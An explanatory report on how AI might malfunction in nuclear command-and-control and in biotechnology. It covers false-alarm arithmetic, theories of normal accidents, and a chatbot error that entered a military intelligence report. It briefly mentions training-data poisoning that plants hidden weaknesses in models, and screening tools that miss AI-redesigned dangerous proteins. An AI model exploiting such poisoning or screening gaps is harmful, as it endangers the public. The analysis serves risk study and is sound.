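# AI malfunctions in nuclear weapons and biotechnology systems, and how to test for them

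## Where AI enters nuclear and biological systems, and what counts as a malfunction

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does tasks that would otherwise need human judgement, such as spotting a missile in a radar return, summarising an intelligence report or proposing the sequence of a new protein. Most AI today uses machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out the rules. Nuclear-armed states are adding AI to the sensors, networks and planning tools that surround their nuclear forces. Biologists use it to design molecules, plan experiments and direct laboratory robots. One undetected error in either field could, at worst, kill very many people, though AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale in either.

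Any estimate of the danger has to start with where AI is used, which is hard to establish. Nuclear command is secret by design, and thousands of biology laboratories have no common register of the software they run.

### Malfunction, misuse and sabotage

A malfunction is a harmful result that no one intended, whether the fault lies in the AI system or with people who relied on it. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, falsely reported an American missile attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to a fault in the system. Oko long predates modern machine learning, but the event resembles an AI malfunction because no one intended the false alarm and a person had to decide how to interpret it.

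Misuse means using a working system for a harmful purpose. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives the example in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* of an adversary fabricating a video of a political leader's statement during a crisis. Sabotage means damaging a system so that it fails its owner. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, mentions poisoned training data, which can create a hidden weakness in a model long before anyone uses it.

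Accidents and sabotage differ in intent, which may not be visible at the time. An officer who sees a false missile track has no quick way of knowing whether a software fault or an intruder put it there. The difference matters a good deal for prevention, because engineers can at least try to estimate how often the inputs that cause accidents occur, but a saboteur searches for the one input that breaks the system.

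### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American version is still partly analogue and has more than 200 components, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. The Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems, according to Shanahan. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the "always/never rule" that governs them, under which the weapons must always be available exactly as ordered, and never without the president's explicit authorisation. An AI fault could break either half of the rule, by making a false alarm more credible or by delaying a valid message.

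The chain begins with early warning, the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a possible missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars pick up the object later in its flight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American systems already detect and track semi-automatically, with human operators interpreting the output.

Sources disagree about how much of this counts as AI, though they may only be using the term differently. The Federation of American Scientists says that early-warning sensors use "simpler forms of AI", but it names no system. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. The two statements are compatible if Shanahan means modern machine learning and the Federation means older statistical pattern recognition, but neither says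 which it means. The most concrete American example is a program that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. It is unclear whether the program has entered service.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited companies to offer software for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Each alert must carry a confidence score and support work with an analyst "in the loop", with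 a human "on the loop", and with neither.

In this field, a system has a human in the loop if a person must act before its output takes effect, and a human on the loop if the output takes effect unless a person steps in. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project among efforts to relieve overworked missile-defence crews. The solicitation does not describe the project as part of NC3, but it would use the kinds of sensor that nuclear warning uses. Bidders must provide documentation that lets the government evaluate the models, but a demonstrated ability to validate performance against realistic operational cases is listed only as an advantage.

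After a detection, officers must assess whether it is an attack, a test, a space launch or the result of a broken sensor. Agahi describes two ways researchers have proposed using AI for this. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to failing equipment. Both would help establish what physically happened, but Agahi doubts that AI can judge whether a launch is a threat, since that depends on political context the system may lack. Whether machine-learning output already reaches these officers is not public.

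Decision-support software, which summarises information or proposes options for a person to decide on, is advancing fastest outside the nuclear forces. The Pentagon's Agent Network project uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It lists the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners, but not US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces.

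There is less to report on transmission, the step that carries an order to the crews. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 and add that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If a defensive tool can block traffic that it classes as hostile, it can also block a genuine message, so the risk depends more on where the tool sits in the network than on whether it is labeled defensive.

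The last place AI can enter is the delivery system, meaning the missile, aircraft or submarine. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an older paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, considers vehicles that could steer around obstacles, loiter and identify targets unaided. It concludes that fully autonomous nuclear weapons are too risky with the technology available at the time, and supports a ban. It describes better communications and decision support as relatively low-risk, but says automated retaliation should be avoided.

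Shanahan worries mainly about AI influencing nuclear decisions from outside the official chain, through the intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning staffs that inform them. He considers this indirect integration "all but certain". A president could then weigh a recommendation without knowing that a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) had drafted part of the assessment behind it. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, examines how changes in non-nuclear command systems could affect nuclear stability. One complication it raises is that civilian companies own much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure involved. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and claims that AI is entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch and so guide action against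 the launcher. This is a critic's interpretation of contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks, and it has not been established for any fielded system.

### Weapons laboratories, Strategic Command and the acceleration strategy

AI use is best documented at the laboratories that look after American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the stockpile, uses AI in modelling and simulation, including "digital twins", computer replicas of existing weapons that staff use to study ageing and performance. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, and an earlier announcement from the laboratory named Livermore and Sandia as fellow users. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches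 OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that the machine supports research into how plutonium ages. A fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) also lists simulation code and "multi-physics design" among its uses.

Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists both regard this as the safer end of the nuclear enterprise. No one has to act on a plutonium model within minutes, and other scientists can check it. But an error in a simulation that survived review could affect judgements about every warhead of one type and remain undetected for years.

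Strategic Command's statements describe how it intends to use AI but do not list the systems that use it. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a person in the loop for nuclear use. Hays also quotes Cotton on opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". This seems to conflict with Shanahan's claim, six months later, that no state intended direct integration, unless Shanahan meant only the launch decision. In August 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said the Pentagon was integrating technologies including AI and autonomous systems while it modernised NC3 and all three legs of the nuclear force. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports his remark that present decisions will serve the country for 50 to 70 years. In another speech that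 month, covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll warned that adversaries' AI may shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

The pressure to adopt comes from higher up. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also styled itself since September 2025, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It was one of three memoranda that day, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains, and the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years by the count of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network among them. Another, GenAI.mil, is to put leading commercial models in the hands of three million staff at all levels of classification.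 Three further instructions bear on safety:

- Staff must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release.
- "Test and evaluation and certification" stands in a list of "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from statute.
- The department is to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what a system does and what its owners want.

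The memorandum's public text neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts nuclear systems, though there is also a classified annex. One of the seven projects, Project Grant, aims to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but these terms are vague. The lack of an exemption matters because much of nuclear surety, the rules and design features that keep the weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, rests on departmental instructions. The public text doesn't make clear whether the board has authority over those instructions. Agent Network's launch announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight. A more certain effect is the indirect one Shanahan describes, in which the people who write the assessments use general-purpose models that are replaced every few months.

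### Russia and China

Little is known for certain about AI in Russia's nuclear systems. Russia inherited Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a Soviet system for sending launch orders if an attack has destroyed the leadership. By most published accounts, its sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a small crew remains part of the procedure. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials, discuss it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a forerunner of present concerns, and they believe that AI is starting to enter command and warning systems. Their view is informed opinion, but any claim that Perimeter now uses machine learning is conjecture. So are estimates of how much Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia has announced, relies on AI to steer.

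Su and colleagues point out that Chinese experts use NC3 to mean mainly the software of command systems, whereas the American term covers the whole infrastructure. They cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, who warns that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt the systems' output in an emergency. This shows that Chinese experts discuss the problem, but it isn't evidence that China has deployed such AI. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover AI in early warning or decision support.

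### Design tools, agents and robots in biology

Biology has no single chain of command. Researchers use AI at several points in the research cycle, mostly in the open.

A biological design tool is a model that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence and is now widely used in laboratories. Newer tools propose sequences for a given purpose. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 yielded working viruses. Most wrong designs, then, fail in the laboratory. A design can do harm by accident only if it works well enough to survive synthesis and growth but behaves in a way its makers did not expect.

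AI agents now also plan experiments that automated laboratories carry out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots. The model proposed recipes for making protein without living cells, the robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for another round. Staff loaded materials and supervised. The trial shows that a model can choose thousands of physical actions that no person has individually approved. It has little bearing on what might happen with a pathogen, because such reactions contain no organism that could escape.

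One safeguard for this work is synthesis screening, in which a supplier checks orders of synthetic DNA for sequences of concern before making them, usually by comparing each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Not every supplier does this. In 2025 a team led from Microsoft found that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that the programs still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work even after they were patched. The team was concerned with deliberate misuse, but the same gap would also let through an order from a customer who did not know that a design tool had proposed something hazardous.

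The other safeguard is containment, which relies on sealed rooms kept below outside pressure, filtered air, interlocked doors and sterilisation of waste. Conventional control software generally runs the equipment. Machine learning could plausibly help predict fan or filter failures, but there is little public evidence that high-containment laboratories use it, and it is not known how far operators let it adjust controls. In a winter 2025–2026 horizon scan, NTI judged that capabilities in the field as a whole were advancing faster than governance and safety measures.

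### How such systems fail

The most familiar fault is a wrong output stated with confidence. In generative models, this is called a hallucination: false content presented as fact. Language models write by predicting what text is likely to come next, and this step doesn't check whether the text is true, so false statements can read as fluently as true ones. A summary for a commander might include a troop movement that appears in no source report, or a laboratory protocol might give a plausible but wrong concentration. Sensor software can also be overconfident. A confidence score of 0.9 is useful only if about nine in ten alerts with that score are real, a property called calibration, and there is hardly any record of real missile attacks to check this against.

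The shortage of cases leads to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Su and colleagues stress that there have been few nuclear crises. Developers who lack real cases must use simulated ones or general-purpose language models. A classifier may then perform very well on every exercise but badly on a new type of missile, an unusual trajectory or a sensor damaged in battle. In biology, a screening program has the same problem with a protein unlike any in its database.

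Sometimes a model does exactly what its developers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. A filter rewarded for removing false missile tracks will remove more of them, but it may also discard a real one. Reducing false alarms raises the risk of missing an attack, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each error. An experiment-planning agent told to maximize an instrument's reading can find conditions that interfere with the instrument. Institutions can also set poor goals. The January 2026 strategy measures success partly by how much staff use AI, which doesn't show whether the AI's answers are right.

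Ordinary software faults can still occur, such as a clock that drifts, two programs that use different units, or an update that changes a message's format. AI adds more connections through which such errors can spread, and Shanahan fears that a minor fault could grow as one model's output becomes another's input. Replacing models frequently makes this worse, because a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

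Finally, a user can misread correct output. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning filter flags 99 per cent of real launches and only 0.1 per cent of harmless events, and that one event in 100,000 is a real launch. Out of ten million events, 100 are launches, and the filter flags 99 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless events. An alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who takes "99 per cent" for the probability of an attack overestimates it about a hundredfold, even though the software worked as specified.

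Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that mistake more likely. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, as in a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists adds that it can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop even if the rules stay the same, because the person who has to press the button no longer makes the decision.

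## Arguments that a rare failure could be catastrophic, and arguments that it would not

An AI error in a nuclear or biological system becomes a catastrophe only if it gets past the people and safeguards around it and its effects then grow. People who disagree about the danger mostly differ on how likely that is. They have no such catastrophe to study, so they argue from calculations about rare events, accidents in other technologies, and research on how people decide under pressure.

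### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate warning filter gives mostly false alarms when harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. A second detector can change that, but only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose that one assessed event in a million is a real attack, and that a detector flags 99.9 per cent of real attacks (its sensitivity) and 0.1 per cent of harmless events (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real by dividing the real alarms by all the alarms:

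(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

The table shows the result in whole numbers, starting with a billion events and adding detectors of the same quality, each fully independent of the others.

| Stage | Real attacks | Harmless events | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by one detector | 999 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
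| Flagged by two detectors | 998 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Flagged by three detectors | 997 | 1 | 99.9% |

Full independence means that a false alarm from one detector does not make a false alarm from the next more likely. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, perhaps because the two detectors shared software, a double alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

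Pessimists argue from this arithmetic that a state acting on an alarm will probably be acting on an error, because real attacks are extremely rare and no detector is perfect. Both premises are hard to dispute. They also assume that a state may act on an alarm. This premise is weaker, because the same arithmetic gives an officer who knows it good reason to distrust a lone alarm and wait, and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 all ended without a launch.

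A political crisis weakens the case for patience. If officers come to believe that one event in a thousand is an attack, then by their reckoning a single alarm from the same detector is real about half the time. That belief may rest on intelligence summaries that another AI system helped to write. The starting figure of one in a million is also invented, because no one has the data to estimate it.

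### Accidents that no one foresees

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more general argument after studying the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties of dangerous technologies. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little room to pause or improvise. Perrow concluded that in a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that no one foresaw and that spreads before anyone understands it. He called such accidents normal, even though they may be rare, because they follow from the system's structure.

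Perrow did not think that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections. He also expected little from better management, because complexity requires local staff who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and one organisation can't fully provide both. His cases included nuclear weapons and research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

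AI plausibly adds to both properties. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that people can in principle trace how a conventional program gets from input to output, but generally cannot do this for an advanced machine-learning model. Automation also removes some of the pauses between steps.

But coupling depends at least as much on nuclear strategy as on software. A state that plans to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land, has minutes to judge an alarm, while one that relies on submarines that would survive an attack can wait for proof. Lin observes that giving up silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, with or without AI, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

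The main weakness of Perrow's argument is that it does not include an estimate of how often accidents will happen. A system with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 5 per cent chance of one over 50 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 39 per cent. Perrow might call an accident inevitable in both systems, but a government would have good reason to treat them differently.

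Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with what is known as high-reliability theory. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric utilities, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backup staff and equipment, constant training, and letting people on the spot make decisions. Even a junior sailor on a carrier, for example, may stop a landing. If nuclear forces and high-containment laboratories meet these conditions, they too could keep serious failures very rare.

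The analogy is imperfect because carrier crews land aircraft every day and get quick, plentiful feedback on small mistakes, while nuclear crews can practise with simulations but have never handled a real attack. Staff whose AI models change every few months would also have little time to learn how each one fails.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered the arsenal a hard test for Perrow's theory, since few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid accidents or more money to spend on preventing them. He used declassified records and interviews to look for dangerous events that high-reliability theory would not predict.

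In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a sentry in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, which was the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Sagan's account of the 1968 crash at Thule, in Greenland, better illustrates how a safeguard can create a hazard. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near the base. It was monitoring Thule's warning radar so that commanders who lost contact with the radar could tell a broken link from an attack. Planners had not considered that the bomber might hit the radar. If it had, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

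Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that organisations learned less from near misses than high-reliability theory suggests, because they had reasons to protect their reputations and blame individuals. La Porte replied in a 1994 comment, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that this made accidents impossible.

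Counting near misses cannot settle the disagreement, because people interpret the same incident differently. The outcome at Volk Field can be credited to luck or to an officer doing his job. Sagan gives strong evidence that unforeseen combinations of events occur even in very careful organisations, but much weaker evidence of how often one would get past every remaining safeguard.

### Scarce data and short deadlines

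Some people also argue from the shortage of real cases that developers can't know how a machine learning model would perform in a nuclear attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, is a prominent proponent of this argument. Peter W. Singer, a strategist who studies future war, makes a similar point in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He writes that no training data exist for fighting nuclear wars, and that records from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide even to the next conventional war.

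The argument proves less than it may seem to. Developers could use their decades of sensor readings from harmless events to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms, but they can measure how often it misses attacks only in simulations.

Distribution shift could make a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime unreliable in a crisis, when states hold more exercises, move more missiles and jam more signals. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* considers an extreme case in which a brittle AI system launches weapons when its owners would not want it to. This could happen only if a state gave the system launch authority.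 A system that only advises can be just as brittle, but a person has a chance to catch its errors.

The argument from time is that people judge worse when they have less time, AI shortens the time available, and so a false alarm becomes more likely to end in a launch. The first premise is well supported. Singer notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. A panellist in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a record of a roundtable with more than 60 specialists, added that diplomacy and other human channels can calm a crisis by slowing everyone down.

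Singer says that nuclear command systems traditionally gave leaders 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. He expects hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, to cut this to less than ten minutes. However, satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider, so states lose the most time if they depend on ground radar or will not act until radar confirms the satellite's report.

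### The case that AI would cut false alarms and buy time

Optimists can use the same arithmetic. If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent without missing more attacks, a lone alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time, up from 0.1 per cent. If two such detectors were fully independent and both raised an alarm, the probability of a real attack would be about 99 per cent. One improved detector would spare officers nine out of ten false alarms, and tired crews might look more carefully at the rest.

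AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If they had 15 minutes and assessment took five, software that did it in one would leave them 14 minutes to decide instead of ten. This helps only if leaders spend the extra minutes thinking, and the gain disappears if commanders or an adversary adopt plans that assume a faster response. In a ChinaTalk discussion, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire ask whether better data and decision support would reduce nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow.

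Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data, but that using it to merge data from early-warning sites might make accidental error more likely. Lin gives an example from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. He argues that an AI system asked to judge from all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic exercise supplies every sensor reading that a real attack would produce, so the readings agree with one another, and someone would have to look beyond them to discover the mistake.

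The argument that a rare failure would not be catastrophic is therefore stronger when AI adds a separate source of evidence than when it combines existing sources into a single verdict. A combined display may be more accurate on an ordinary day, but in a crisis it could hide a disagreement between sensors that would have alerted an officer to a problem.

### Whether leaders would defer to a machine

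Singer argues that AI will not start a nuclear war because no government will let it. He notes that opponents could manipulate a system's inputs, and that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. But his main premise is that leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, or to blindly follow a machine's advice against their own view. He expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch.

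Armed forces also seem to have little demand for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding moving targets and assessing strikes in long conventional campaigns, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is useful evidence, although a state might not advertise its most secret projects. Lin agrees with Singer on the narrow claim that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch.

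Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give a reason why a leader might still let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. A threat to start one is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine in advance can no longer back down, which makes the threat more credible. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes the two political scientists' experiment on over 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens. Participants read that Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening NATO with a nuclear strike if the alliance intervened. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system did.

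Citizens who read about the automated system were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The members of parliament were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position. The results suggest that an automated threat has some coercive value, which gives leaders a motive to make one, but they don't show whether any leader would accept the risk of a malfunction. A leader might prefer to claim to have such a system without building one.

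A more common objection is that a machine can shape a decision without making it. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation for the national leader. A person would still be in the loop, with no information except what the system supplied. Singer's leader refuses to follow advice that contradicts his own judgement, but in Lin's example the leader's judgement would itself be based on the system's information.

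A leader's confidence may even make the problem worse. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A confident leader would have little reason to resist such advice.

An incident in spring 2026, which CNN reported in September citing unnamed sources, shows how an AI error can reach commanders without anyone deciding to trust a machine. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says that an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The New Republic's *U.S.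 Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that the threat was false.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) treats the episode as a warning against relying on a human in the loop. Many people were in this loop, and one of them passed the error on in a format that readers trusted, though others caught it before the boarding. The operation was conventional, with more time and lower stakes than a nuclear alert. The Pentagon had not commented officially when the press accounts appeared, so the details remain unconfirmed.

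The incident would not trouble Singer much, because the second half of his essay argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and speed. He disagrees with the pessimists largely about where to direct money and regulation.

### Risk that depends on the function

Lin avoids a verdict on AI as a whole. He places its uses in the nuclear enterprise between two extremes, from the auto-complete feature in a word processor, which nobody objects to, to the launch decision, for which he thinks the use of AI absurd. For everything in between, he offers six conditions that make a use less risky:

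- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Companies are developing the same or a similar application commercially, so the military can draw on their experience.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- Evaluators can check the output against a clear truth.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the worst results of a failure.

Lin does not combine these criteria into a score, because they measure different things, but he thinks a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets. Predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part is about to fail, meets most of them. Recommending a course of action in a crisis does badly on them, because time is short and no one can check a judgement about an enemy's intentions against a known answer.

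He also describes uses of AI that could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates the people it trusts with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debt or drug use. AI could sort the incoming records and flag some for a person to review. The base-rate problem applies here too, so most flags might well be false. But reviewers can correct a false flag if they have time and treat it as a reason to look further, so an error rate that would be dangerous in missile warning may be tolerable in personnel screening.

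Lin's conditions are a practical way to compare individual uses, but they are less suited to the accidents Perrow described, in which components that each look safe interact badly. Uses also change over time. A tool approved for drafting background papers may later be used to summarise a crisis, and the Federation of American Scientists warns of such "function creep".

Some of the relevant functions are outside the nuclear enterprise. Lin's example is an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, that side could see the attack as a threat to its deterrent.

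### Biased and overloaded decision-makers

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin is the same Lin mentioned earlier. On their account, a leader could make a bad decision even without deferring to a machine, and even if no computer had launch authority.

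Its psychological premise has experimental support. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Several mental habits raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. These included the affect heuristic, in which people judge an option by how it makes them feel, and psychic numbing, in which concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose.

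This evidence is limited because it comes from a survey of the public, not from presidents with advisers, and because respondents showed these biases without AI. It is plausible, but still an inference, that AI would amplify such biases in a real crisis. For example, a summary that gives a precise estimate of American deaths but describes foreign casualties vaguely could push a reader towards a strike, even if every sentence in it were accurate. Better-designed software might instead describe the foreign deaths just as precisely.

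The article's main argument against the optimists is that accuracy is not enough. A system could reduce false alarms, produce no hallucinations and still give a leader more material than they can absorb in ten minutes. The article also complicates Lin's earlier test by function, because summarising sounds like a clerical task but its effect depends on who reads the summary and when. The two works are still compatible, since the earlier one already treats short review time and unverifiable judgements as signs of danger.

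Slovic (2026) goes further in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that AI's deceptions and our self-deceptions may make nuclear war inevitable unless states eliminate the weapons. Like Perrow, he uses "inevitable" without giving a rate. His argument does highlight a point narrower proposals can miss, that the scale of the harm comes from the arsenals and the plans for using them, whatever software surrounds them.

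### Why an agent that spreads is different

In most industrial accidents, the amount of dangerous material limits the harm. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but the tank held a limited amount of gas, which thinned as it drifted. A virus that passes between people multiplies as it spreads, so the size of the original leak matters less than what happens afterwards.

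Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. A small biological difference can move R from below 1 to above it, and so turn a minor incident into a pandemic. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person has an expected total size of 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − R). An R of 0.5 gives two cases on average, and an R of 0.9 gives ten. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit until immunity, changed behaviour or public-health measures bring R down. With an R of 2, the tenth round of infection after the first case contains 1,024 people.

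Many outbreaks die out by chance even when R, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1, because the first patient may infect nobody. In a simple model where patients infect others at a steady rate until they recover at a random moment, the probability that an outbreak starting with one patient dies out is 1 ÷ R, or one half when R is 2. Real transmission is often more uneven. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, found that most people with SARS, a severe coronavirus disease, infected few others or none, while a few infected many. With that degree of unevenness and an R of 3, about three in four such outbreaks would die out.

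Most laboratory errors stay small, partly because most laboratories work with material that cannot spread between people. A designed protein can't copy itself, for example, and a virus that infects only bacteria can't infect staff. A dangerous pathogen that spills has to infect someone before it can spread, and protective equipment makes that less likely. If someone is infected, health workers can trace and isolate their contacts, as they did after SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004.

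However, a record of small accidents is less reassuring than it looks. If each escape has a one-in-four chance of taking hold, ten escapes have about a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one sustained outbreak, unless health workers stop it. The first nine might still die out and be mistaken for proof that the safeguards work.

For AI to cause a catastrophic outbreak by accident, a system would have to help create or mishandle a contagious pathogen, the pathogen would have to escape and start spreading among people, and the response would have to come too late. The least plausible scenario is an AI tool designing a new pandemic virus by mistake, because most designs fail, few viruses spread well between people, and a laboratory would have to build and grow the virus without recognizing the danger. A more ordinary error seems more likely to matter. For example, one of the few laboratories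 that already hold contagious pathogens could receive a wrong instruction for killing a virus before it leaves containment.

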